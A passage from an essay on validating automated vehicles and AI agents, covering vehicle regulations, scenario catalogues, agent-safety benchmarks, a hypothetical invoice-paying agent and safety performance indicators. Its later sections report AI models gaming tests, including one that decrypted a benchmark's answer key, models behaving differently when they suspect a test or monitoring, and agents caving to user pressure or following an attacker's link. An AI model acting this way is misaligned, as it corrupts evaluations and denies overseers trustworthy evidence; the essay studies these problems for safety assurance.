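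Governments also have economic reasons to want common methods. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that a common safety baseline and shared assessment methods lower the cost of entering a market, make cross-border deployment possible and help safety technology spread. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, says in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that uniform requirements and testing spare developers the confusion and extra work that fragmented approaches have caused.

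These are strong reasons to have tests, but no authority in this field relies on tests alone. Even Regulation No. 157, which covers motorway driving with a driver ready to take over, includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept and requires the manufacturer to report critical incidents. Rules for driverless cars add many more requirements.

### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

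*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking themselves in a predefined car park. According to its preamble, the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to these uses. Limiting the uses therefore also limits the scenarios that the catalogue has to cover.

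The tests use three kinds of scenario. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, uncritical situations in which the vehicle operates normally, such as letting a cyclist merge. Critical scenarios include very improbable conditions, as well as heavy rain, glare and misunderstandings between people and the vehicle. In failure scenarios, a component breaks. For example, a shuttle might lose a sensor and have to stop safely.

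The manufacturer must also argue that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. In its application, it must explain which scenarios it selected, what acceptance criteria it used and how the vehicle handles conditions outside its operational design domain. The authority assesses this safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management and simulation results.

Tests alone can't show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, because the regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if, overall, it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A shuttle might pass 99 scenarios and fail one. Whether its total risk is higher than a human driver's then depends on how often the failed scenario occurs in service and how bad the outcome is. Someone has to supply those frequencies and justify them.

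After approval, the manufacturer has to collect evidence on how safely the vehicles perform in the field, which the Commission calls in-service monitoring, and report relevant data to the authorities, which it calls in-service reporting. A manufacturer will presumably monitor far more than it reports.

### The UN's global rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulation calls its validation approach a multi-pillar method because it combines several kinds of evidence. The scenario catalogue supplies situations for simulation and track tests. Drives on public roads add unstaged situations. Auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring continues after release.

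Results from one pillar can also be used to check those from another. A manufacturer might run all 30,176 cut-ins in a simulator and repeat twenty of them on a track. If the real car brakes half a second later than the simulated one, the other simulated results are much weaker evidence, however many there are.

The new rules on automated driving systems, which the forum adopted in June 2026, come in two versions for two treaties. The version for the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected entry into force to take roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. An AFP report carried by CTV News puts the number of parties at 62, so at least 13 would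 have to object. More than half of the 62 took part in the June vote, which was unanimous, so the regulation seems very likely to enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It doesn't bind anyone directly. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each member is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into its own law, and has to give reasons if it decides it can't. China has already announced national rules with more detailed provisions.

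Under both versions, manufacturers have to do the following:

- **Test** the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible.
- **Argue** in a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with a safety management system that an auditor has examined.
- **Report** on performance after release. The vehicles must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data.

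The balance between these parts has shifted since Regulation No. 157. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also describes the draft as emphasising the safety case rather than a single performance threshold. The shift is probably due to the wider scope of the new rules. Regulation No. 157 began with one task that involved few manoeuvres on one type of road, so experts could list most of what other vehicles do. The new rules cover everything from shuttles to lorries, on any road the manufacturer chooses, and no catalogue could contain every situation those vehicles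 might meet.

This shift reduces the comparability that made fixed tests attractive. The new regulation keeps the competent and careful driver as its general standard, but each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies that standard. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not treat any one approach as better. If one manufacturer uses a reaction-time model and another uses crash statistics, an authority will struggle to tell whose cars are safer.

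In papers for an October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain pointed to requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and to assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, where a single AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. Such systems are hard to inspect, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find out why one crashed. Japan has so far proposed only a process for working out what to require of them. Among automated driving systems, these are the most similar to the invoice agent. They make both methods less reliable, because a test result means less if the run is hard to reproduce, and a safety case has less support for its argument if nobody can explain the system's decisions.

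### Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the approval and oversight of automated vehicles into three stages. The first is type approval, which checks the vehicle against technical standards. The government plans to use the UN regulation for this stage, including its evaluation of test methods and its safety case. The second is authorisation, which establishes whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. In the third, a regulator can monitor safety data, enforce compliance and impose sanctions, and a separate body can investigate incidents. The Secretary of State for Transport must also assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year.

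The Act requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or safer. The government's June 2026 draft proposes "equivalent" safety, partly because nobody has a measurable definition of a higher level. Some people it consulted found this unambitious. The government replies that careful and competent drivers are a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

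To make the standard testable, the draft describes behaviours instead of crash rates: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. But a company applying to enter the British market may have no such record, and an American record may not apply to British roads, so judging the vehicle's behaviour makes sense. The details of the authorisation process are still undecided.

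The agencies that run British driving tests and vehicle approvals have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles, initially for pilot schemes. The Dutch approval authority is considering something similar for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. An examiner can recognise many kinds of good driving that a braking formula leaves out, such as giving a nervous cyclist more room, but two examiners may disagree about the same drive.

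## Whether a list of test scenarios can be enough for an agent

The invoice company could do as the vehicle authorities did and turn its 500 test invoices into a catalogue with a pass mark for each. If the agent passes every test, the company's decision on whether to connect it to the bank account should depend on how much the company can learn from a list of tests.

Koopman thinks that a list can't show enough for autonomous vehicles. He and two co-authors gave their reasons in a series of blog posts taken from a conference paper, among them Koopman, Kane and Black's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). Together, the posts contain an argument with four premises:

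1. Nobody can list all the situations in which the system might do harm.
2. The situations missing from the list account for a substantial share of the risk.
3. People who design tests vary the things that matter to people, and the system may respond to something else.
4. When a system passes a known list, this shows only that it lacks the faults that the list can find.

If a list omits situations that carry much of the risk, passing its tests can't show that the system is safe. The points about test design and known lists also cast doubt on a pass in the situations that are on the list. But Koopman and his co-authors were writing about cars, and a software agent differs from a car in ways that might weaken any of these four points.

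### Can anyone list the situations?

The invoice agent has 3.5 billion possible sequences of twenty tool calls, but that number alone is weak evidence that a list of test scenarios cannot be enough. Most of the sequences are harmless, and one test may represent a great many of them. Looking for dangerous situations missing from an existing list is more informative.

Researchers have published several such lists for agents, which they call benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench consists of everyday tasks with tools for email, health care, travel and so on. AgentHarm contains 44 harmful scenarios in four wordings each. ToolSafety is a collection of more than 15,000 conversations in which an assistant can call real-world software services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, took four environments from each benchmark (an environment is a set of tools with the data they work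 on) and measured what the benchmarks miss. Their method, SafeAudit, has four steps:

1. For each case in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. An algorithm and a human reviewer reduce these to a compact set, which had between 7 and 20 rules per environment for one of the models. The set is large enough to deal with every unsafe case in the benchmark.
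3. A language model writes 500 new cases for the same tools. It first describes 25 ways in which a chain of tool calls could go wrong, such as a search that returns two people with similar titles, and then turns each into 20 concrete tasks.
4. The agent attempts the new cases while the rules go into its instructions one after another. As soon as a judge, also a language model, finds the agent's actions in a case safe, that case drops out.

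Chen and colleagues call the share of cases left at the end the "uncovered rate". An agent with these rules resembles one whose developer has run the benchmark and fixed everything it found, so the remaining failures are those the developer would still have after making the fixes.

| Model | Environments | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest uncovered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 12.8% | 78.0% |
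| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 | 5.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 27.8% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 19.8% | 33.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 6.6% | 13.4% |

The comparison also included 500 cases from each of two simpler methods. One asks a model directly for possible failures, and the other, adapted from a method called SIRAJ, starts from a fixed set of risk categories. SafeAudit's cases had the highest uncovered rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of older model and environment.

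The paper's main claim is that SafeAudit finds more than 20% of unsafe behaviour that existing benchmarks fail to expose. The three older models in the first rows of its table average about 31%, which supports the claim for them as a group. But all twelve of their AgentHarm results were below 20%, and GPT-5 stayed below 14% in all five of its environments. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may well do better still.

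Much of the uncovered rate must depend on how well a model applies a rule to a case that the rule doesn't mention. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B scored differently even though both had rules from the same benchmark, and they should have scored about the same if the rate measured only what that benchmark left out. In a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues compared the leftover failures with the benchmarks' own cases by how the error arises, at what stage, and which detail separates the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the failures were new in at least one of these respects, and the rest were variants of cases already in the benchmarks.

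The uncovered rate also does not measure how often an agent would fail in use, because every test case contains a trap. Chen and colleagues told the generator to discard any failure that a simple rule would block, and to word requests as if somebody had already checked the details. In the banking environment, GPT-5 fell into 6.6% of the traps, but nobody knows how often such traps occur in a real bank's work. If one task in a thousand contained a trap, GPT-5 would fail about once in 15,000 tasks.

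The judge is 91.5% accurate, so some of GPT-5's few remaining failures may be judging errors. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% for email but rose from 37.8% to 43.6% for banking. SafeAudit drops a case after a single safe run, so it will hardly ever count a case that the agent fails only half the time.

One of the failures could have happened in the invoice company's own mailbox. A user wanted the agent to answer an email about an invoice and include the payment link from that email. The agent replied in the right thread but took the link from another, forwarded thread, which may have come from an attacker. Every step looked correct, and the benchmark had no case of this kind. Such a case is easy to add now that the failure is known, just as it was easy to write a test with an articulated bus after the robotaxi had driven into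 one.

Defenders of catalogues can reply that a catalogue doesn't have to list every situation separately. In a vehicle catalogue, the entry "a van cuts in" covers tens of thousands of concrete scenarios, because each quantity in it has a range. An invoice catalogue could likewise give ranges for the amount, the age of the message, the number of suppliers with similar names and the number of threads that mention the invoice. A test at some value in that last range would have exposed the mix-up of threads.

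This reply works well for what Koopman, Kane and Black call corner cases, which are combinations of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road with low sun and a pedestrian. They recommend testing as many of these as the budget allows. They use "edge case" for a rare situation that needs special attention in the design and hasn't had it. Ranges help with edge cases only if somebody has thought of the right quantity to vary. The catalogue would include the number of threads, for example, only if somebody already suspected that the agent might confuse one thread with another.

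Test results also generalise less reliably across wordings than across distances and speeds. A car that avoids a van at a gap of 12 metres will very probably avoid it at 13, but there is no similar assurance that an agent that handles one wording of an email correctly will handle another. Testing a sample of wordings therefore supports a much weaker conclusion about untested ones.

### Letting a machine write the list

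If people can't think of enough situations, language models might be able to generate the rest. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build a catalogue of 1,072 scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. Human experts defined sixteen kinds of failure and wrote seven scenarios for each. GPT-5.4 then generated another hundred for each kind, and a filter kept the best sixty.

In each test, GPT-5.4 also plays a user who pressures the agent and adapts to what it does. The agent works with simulated tools for up to four turns, and a judge reads the whole record of the test. In one scenario, the agent handles a building permit. According to the summary in the file, the building has passed all inspections, but the source records show that the fire inspectors still have to come back. The agent looked up the records, reported finding no discrepancy, and closed the permit when the user insisted.

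Jia and colleagues ran 12 agents through every scenario twice, for a total of 25,728 runs, and on average the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80%. Like SafeAudit's rates, these come from scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behavior, and these scenarios also included a persistent user.

Two annotators also reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their ratings were at least acceptable on every count. Judging whether the agents acted safely was harder. Two annotators who read the same run agreed in only 80% of cases, and the GPT-5.4 judge agreed with individual annotators in 78.1%. A tester can see whether the car touched the van, but a catalogue for agents gives results that clear only where the pass criterion is as easy to check, such as "no money left the account".

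Machine generation is useful because it makes a list much longer with little effort. But people came up with the sixteen kinds of failure, and the filter removed candidates with boundary problems or poor quality. The same model also wrote the scenarios, played the user and served as the main judge, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three. Its agreement with three other judge models was mostly above 85%, which reduces the concern about judging. Jia and colleagues say that their scenarios can't cover every failure that might occur in real use, and that simulated tools lack the ambiguity and unreliability of real ones.

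The premise that nobody can list every situation therefore holds for agents. But the figures for GPT-5 suggest that a good model handles many of the unlisted ones.

### How much the missing situations matter

A list with gaps may still be good enough if the gaps contain little risk. Two hypothetical agents illustrate why this condition matters. Both make a bad payment in one task out of a thousand, but one has 10 fairly common types of hazard and the other has 100,000 very rare ones. In both cases, the company permanently fixes each type of hazard after seeing it once.

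If a type occurs with probability p in each task, the probability that it stays unseen through N tasks is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With K types, the remaining risk per task is on average

K × p × (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

After 100,000 tasks, this gives:

| | 10 common types | 100,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each type, per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Total risk at the start | 0.001 | 0.001 |
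| Probability that a given type is still unseen | 0.000045 | 0.999 |
| Types found and fixed | practically all 10 | about 100 |
| Total risk left | 0.00000005 | 0.000999 |

The agent with common hazards now makes one bad payment in about 22 million tasks. The agent with rare hazards still makes one in about a thousand tasks, even though its developers have fixed a hundred problems and probably think they have made good progress. A catalogue built from those hundred problems would be long and well founded, and the agent would pass it. Koopman and Widen suspect that hazards on the road have this kind of heavy tail.

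Nobody has measured which of the two a real agent resembles more. SafeAudit found many new types of failure, but its cases aren't sampled from real work, so they can't show how often each type occurs. The company's own incident log would help, because new types would keep appearing in one case and soon stop in the other. For agents, the claim that the missing situations carry much of the risk is currently the least well supported of the four premises.

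The calculation also assumes that each fix removes one type of hazard, which is often too pessimistic for software. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs from all sixteen kinds of failure and traced 143 of them to four causes: weak reasoning about authority (48), giving in to pressure (40), misreading the context (29) and too little thought about consequences (26). A change that fixed one of these causes would remove many types of hazard at once. Nobody has a simple fix for misreading the context, but a better model may reduce it, and GPT-5's low figures are consistent with this. Restricting the payment tool to registered accounts also removes a whole group of hazards at once.

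The calculation is too optimistic when fraud is possible, because it assumes that a type of hazard keeps the same low probability. Koopman and his co-authors point out that rare events can arrive in clusters, as when every car in a fleet meets pedestrians in strange costumes on the same Halloween night. They compare such clusters to a zero-day attack, in which criminals use a software flaw before anyone can repair it. The invoice agent can face an actual attack of this kind. A fraudster who discovers a wording that makes the agent pay will send it again the same afternoon, and also to other companies whose agents run on the same model. A hazard that had a probability of one in 100 million in last year's mail can then become the most common hazard of the week.

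Software has one large advantage over cars here, which is that tests are cheap to replay. A company can run its agent on 100,000 recorded invoices for the price of the model calls, and do so again after every change. Koopman and his co-authors object to developers who count test miles from before the last change. A repair can introduce a new fault, so the count should go back to zero each time. Starting over is quite feasible for an agent, though hopeless for a car that needs millions of miles.

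But the recordings contain only events that happened, however often the company replays them. Koopman and his co-authors make this point about simulators, which don't reduce the distance somebody has to drive to come across rare events. A company that receives 2,000 invoices a month needs more than four years to collect 100,000, and would need about 4,000 years to collect 100 million. A software supplier that pooled many customers' records would collect records much faster. Recordings also hold only the answers to the tool calls that the agent made at the time. If a new version searches the mailbox for something else, somebody has to make up the result.

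### Varying the wrong things

The third premise is about tests that look complete to the people who wrote them. Koopman, Kane and Black's *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) gives a hypothetical example. In a car's training data, pedestrians' shirt colour happens to correlate with whether they step into the road, and the car learns to use this correlation. The testers vary the things they consider relevant to a pedestrian, but not shirt colour, because no human driver would think it mattered.

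AgentHarm includes four wordings of each scenario, with detailed or brief instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to use. These are reasonable things to vary, but other experiments have found that language models also respond to factors that a tester might easily leave constant.

A list of scenarios can leave out details that change a model's answers, such as a remark about monitoring. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside some value, such as sympathy. The models read in one version that somebody might monitor their answers, and in another that nobody would. The share of answers that followed the rule differed between the two versions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the models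 were fairly old and none had tools, so the effect may be a different size in current agents. Still, a tester who varied the dilemmas, values and rules but not the remark about monitoring would have missed the effect.

Task length is another example. Jia and colleagues repeated 180 of their scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. In scenarios about staying reliable over many steps, it rose from 62.9% to 80%. If the invoice company tests its agent on one invoice at a time and then lets it work through a whole afternoon's mail in a single run, its tests leave out the effect of task length, which may matter a good deal.

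Randomly varying the test cases can reveal influences on a system that the tester didn't suspect. Koopman and his co-authors mention the technique as a way to make tests harder to memorise. For an agent, it takes very little effort to vary the order of the emails, the time of day, the sender's tone or the language, even if these seem irrelevant. If the agent then fails more often on invoices that arrive after 6 p.m., the tester has found that arrival time affects it. For software, this considerably weakens the premise that a tester must know in advance what the system responds to, although somebody still has to decide what to randomise.

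### Passing a list that is already known

Programmers call the fourth premise the "pesticide paradox". Just as a pesticide leaves the insects it can't kill, correcting a program until it passes a set of tests leaves the faults those tests can't find. SafeAudit comes close to demonstrating this. Its rules remove the failures that the benchmark can find, and the new cases then show the failures that remain.

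A pass may mean even less if the system learns. Koopman and his co-authors warn that such a system can over-fit to a fixed test, as if it had memorised the answers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the benchmarks that researchers publish online.

An agent with a web browser can even look for the answers during the test. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark a question came from, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. The effect on the score seems to have been small. When Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and marked them as wrong, the model's score on that benchmark fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

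The invoice company can avoid most of this by writing its own test invoices and keeping them private. The testing bodies for lane-keeping systems take a similar precaution by choosing the exact speeds and gaps themselves. Keeping tests private prevents the answers from reaching a model in advance, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as test awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests. It collected 746 records of model behaviour, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use record, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between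 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

The clues that reveal a test can be quite ordinary. In an earlier study reported in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, models cited unusual formatting and made-up web pages, and some named the benchmark. They also mistook real conversations for tests too often. All of them would probably recognize that an invoice from "Sample Supplies Ltd" in an otherwise empty mailbox was part of a test.

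These studies asked the models a direct question, but a study that OpenAI published on 3 November 2026 looked at what models write without being asked. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings with the same models in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

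All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The reason seems to be what they thought the test was about. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The tests and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models is a small sample, but the result shows that test awareness can also make an agent look less safe than it is.

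Scenario tests can also make a model look better behaved than it is if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers identified signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that go with fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then behaved badly more often in some cases, though still no worse overall than its predecessors. Counting what a model writes about tests can miss some of its suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity pointed to a suspicion of being in a test in about 29% of test records.

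How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is still in dispute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. But *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. The invoice company can't assume that its test results are wrong, but the results alone don't show in which direction they might be off.

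The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and there is some evidence that this works. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed rather than from predictions of what might go wrong. It reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Although this is a company's account of its own product, it is the best argument for lists among the evidence on agents, because it connects test scores with what happened afterwards.

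Realism is hard to maintain, however. Infobae reports that OpenAI also found that a test which seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Replays of real conversations are also less faithful to real work than they appear. Models can recognize them as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Li and colleagues tried a related technique, in which one model rewrites the last messages of another model's real conversation. After nine rewritten messages, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

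### What a passed catalogue establishes

If the agent passes all 500 invoice tests, the company knows that this version, with this model and these tools, handled each case correctly at least once. The number of runs matters because the agent's output varies between runs. An agent that mishandles a certain forged invoice one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run, but only about a 4% chance of passing thirty in a row. A useful catalogue therefore lists how often the agent has to pass each case.

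An agent can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a car may avoid hitting a pedestrian only because its route planner chose another path. Similarly, the invoice agent might refuse a forged invoice only because the attachment didn't open. The records of its tool calls will usually show this, so a tester should read at least a sample of them.

With these precautions, a pass shows that the agent is basically competent and doesn't make the mistakes the company already knows about. This is useful because many real losses come from known mistakes. The catalogue is even more useful when something changes. If the supplier replaces the model, for example, the company can repeat all the tests overnight. A failure is also stronger evidence than a pass, since one payment to a forged account refutes the claim that the agent never makes such payments.

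Passing the tests gives a failure rate only if they are a representative sample of the real work. If they are, the arithmetic from road testing applies. Koopman and his co-authors calculate that a car must drive 255 million miles without a fatal crash to give 95% confidence that such crashes happen no more than once in 85 million miles, a third of that distance. By the same rule, 500 random invoices without an error would give 95% confidence that the agent gets no more than about one in 167 wrong, and a claim of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 invoices without an error. The catalogue supports neither claim, because its cases were deliberately chosen to be difficult. It may be better evidence about fraud than 500 ordinary invoices, but it can't be used to estimate next month's failure rate.

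A short list of scenarios can be enough for some parts of the agent. The payment tool's account check is ordinary code that does one thing. A tester can try a registered account, an unregistered account, an account number with a missing digit, and an empty field, then read the code to confirm that nothing else affects the result.

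## Field feedback and the measurement of surprises

When the invoice agent goes into service, its safety case still contains assumptions that only real invoices can test. UL 4600 therefore requires the developer to keep measuring. Koopman (2021) writes in slides on automated vehicle safety that the purpose of this field feedback is to handle surprises.

Suppose the safety case claims that the agent never pays a bill twice. Before release, the company attaches a measurement to this claim, such as the number of double payments the accounts department finds each month. If the figure is higher than the claim allows, the company looks for the cause. Perhaps two suppliers have merged, and both offices sent the same bill under different invoice numbers.

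The company can then respond in several ways, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* sets out for vehicles. It can correct the safety case, which assumed that one bill has one number, or it can change the agent. It can also restrict the agent, for instance by sending all invoices from merged suppliers to the clerk, much as a car company might lower its vehicles' speed or keep them out of a district.

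### What makes a figure a safety performance indicator

Not every figure that a company collects can correct a safety case in this way. According to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, an indicator needs four parts:

- a metric, such as incidents per million kilometres or mistakes per thousand repairs;
- evidence, which means that the value comes from measurement and not from a theoretical calculation;
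- a threshold, because a camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough in a car with other sensors and far too poor in a car without them;
- a claim in the safety case, which counts as falsified when the metric crosses the threshold.

A figure that lacks a threshold or a claim is an ordinary performance figure. Examples could be how smoothly a car takes corners, or the share of invoices that the invoice agent settles without asking the clerk. Managers will want to know this share, but an agent can raise it by asking less often than it should.

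An indicator also differs from a runtime alarm, which reacts to a single event as it happens. The payment tool raises such an alarm when it blocks a transfer. An indicator may become informative only after months of data from many machines. If a car maker's safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident in one car isn't enough to tell whether the fleet has exceeded that rate.

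The claim is false if the metric crosses the threshold, but it may also be false if the metric never does, because the metric may not detect every way the claim can fail.

In safety engineering, lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators give warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends checking the forecasts from leading indicators against the harm that later occurs.

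### Three indicators for the invoice agent

The company receives 2,000 invoices a month and might start with these:

| Claim | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only into accounts on file. | Payments on the bank statement to accounts that were not in the register that day | 1 payment |
| At most one payment in 1,000 is a duplicate or has the wrong amount. | Errors that a clerk finds in 300 randomly chosen payments a month, added up over a year | 8 errors in 3,600 payments |
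| The agent tries to pay an account not on file for at most one invoice in 1,000. | Attempts that the payment tool blocks | 6 attempts in a month |

The first metric comes from the bank because the agent's own records could repeat the agent's mistake. A single such payment would refute the claim.

The second threshold is harder to choose. An agent with exactly the permitted error rate, one in 1,000 payments, will average 3.6 errors in a sample of 3,600. A threshold of four errors would wrongly flag this agent almost half the time, while a threshold of eight would do so only about 3% of the time. But with a threshold of eight, an agent with twice the permitted error rate would go unflagged more than half the time.

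The third is a leading indicator. A blocked attempt does no harm, but six in a month, when the claim allows for two on average, mean that the company relies on the account check more than its safety case assumes.

All three indicators could look fine while money disappears. If a fraudster persuades the clerk to enter a false account in the register, the agent will pay into an account that is on file, in the right amount and only once. *Towards an Argument Pattern* therefore recommends monitoring the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs and no lower-level indicator crossed its threshold beforehand, that is a sign that the set has a gap. If an indicator crosses its threshold again before the staff have explained the previous crossing, they are falling behind.

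### Counting surprises

Each indicator in the table is tied to a claim that somebody thought of. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes that developers track how often surprises occur to learn about what nobody thought of.

A surprise reveals a gap in the requirements or in the description of the environment. If the company told the agent to reject duplicate bills and it pays one because of a programming error, that is an ordinary bug. But suppose a supplier sends a credit note, which reduces what the company owes. If the agent pays it like a bill because nobody had considered credit notes, that is a surprise. Somebody has to examine each incident to decide which it was, because counts of how often a safety driver takes over or the agent gives up include both.

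The idea comes from software reliability growth models, which engineers have used for more than 40 years to decide when to release a program. A team tests the program, repairs the bugs it finds, and plots how many it found each week. If the count falls from 40 to 15 to 4, the team can extrapolate the curve to estimate how many more bugs another month of testing would uncover. Many formulas can describe the curve, each with its own assumptions. Koopman applies the same reasoning to surprises. If they arrive every hour in testing, they will probably keep arriving about that often after release. If none has arrived in many thousands of hours, an hourly rate is very unlikely.

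A rising rate of surprises may mean that the agent has become worse at dealing with novelty, or that the world has changed, as when the company takes over a foreign firm and its suppliers. A falling rate does not necessarily mean the agent has improved, because people may have stopped looking. Many surprises do no immediate harm, and a busy clerk who corrects an odd payment proposal in ten seconds has little reason to write it down.

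The time since the last surprise varies too much to be a reliable measure of how rare surprises have become. *STADS* (2018) gives an example from a test of an image-processing program. A tool fed the program millions of randomly altered files and recorded which paths they took through its code. Between hour 12 and hour 24, new paths became about ten times rarer, according to an estimate that uses more of the data. Yet the time since the last new path fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, as if new paths had become more common.

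### The chance that the next task brings something new

That estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the number of observations. After 12 hours of the image-processing test, 447 paths had occurred exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, which gives 7 in a million. After a day, 95 paths had occurred exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, which gives 0.8 in a million.

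Suppose an agent has completed 200,000 tasks, and 12 kinds of surprise have occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next task brings a new kind is

12 / 200,000 = 6 in 100,000

This works because, if the 200,000 tasks are shuffled, the last one is of a new kind only if no other task is of that kind, which is true of 12 of the 200,000. Kinds that occurred twenty times don't enter the calculation, since the last task can't be the first occurrence of any of them.

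A company with 24,000 invoices a year would then expect about three new kinds of surprise every two years. The estimate is rough because the count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one in which the true probability can differ from its average by up to √(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the number of observations and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 200,000 tasks and γ = 0.05, this margin alone is about 470 in 100,000, nearly eighty times the estimate.

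The result also depends on how narrowly the company defines a kind. If it files every forged email under "fraud", another forgery will never count as new, but if it distinguishes forgeries by language, wording and attachment, almost every one will. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect with wearable motion sensors. It divides the same 1,533 recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, then into 78 by adding how vigorous the movement was. With each refinement, a larger share of what the device would encounter in use fell into poorly covered states. A company can therefore get a low number by using broad categories.

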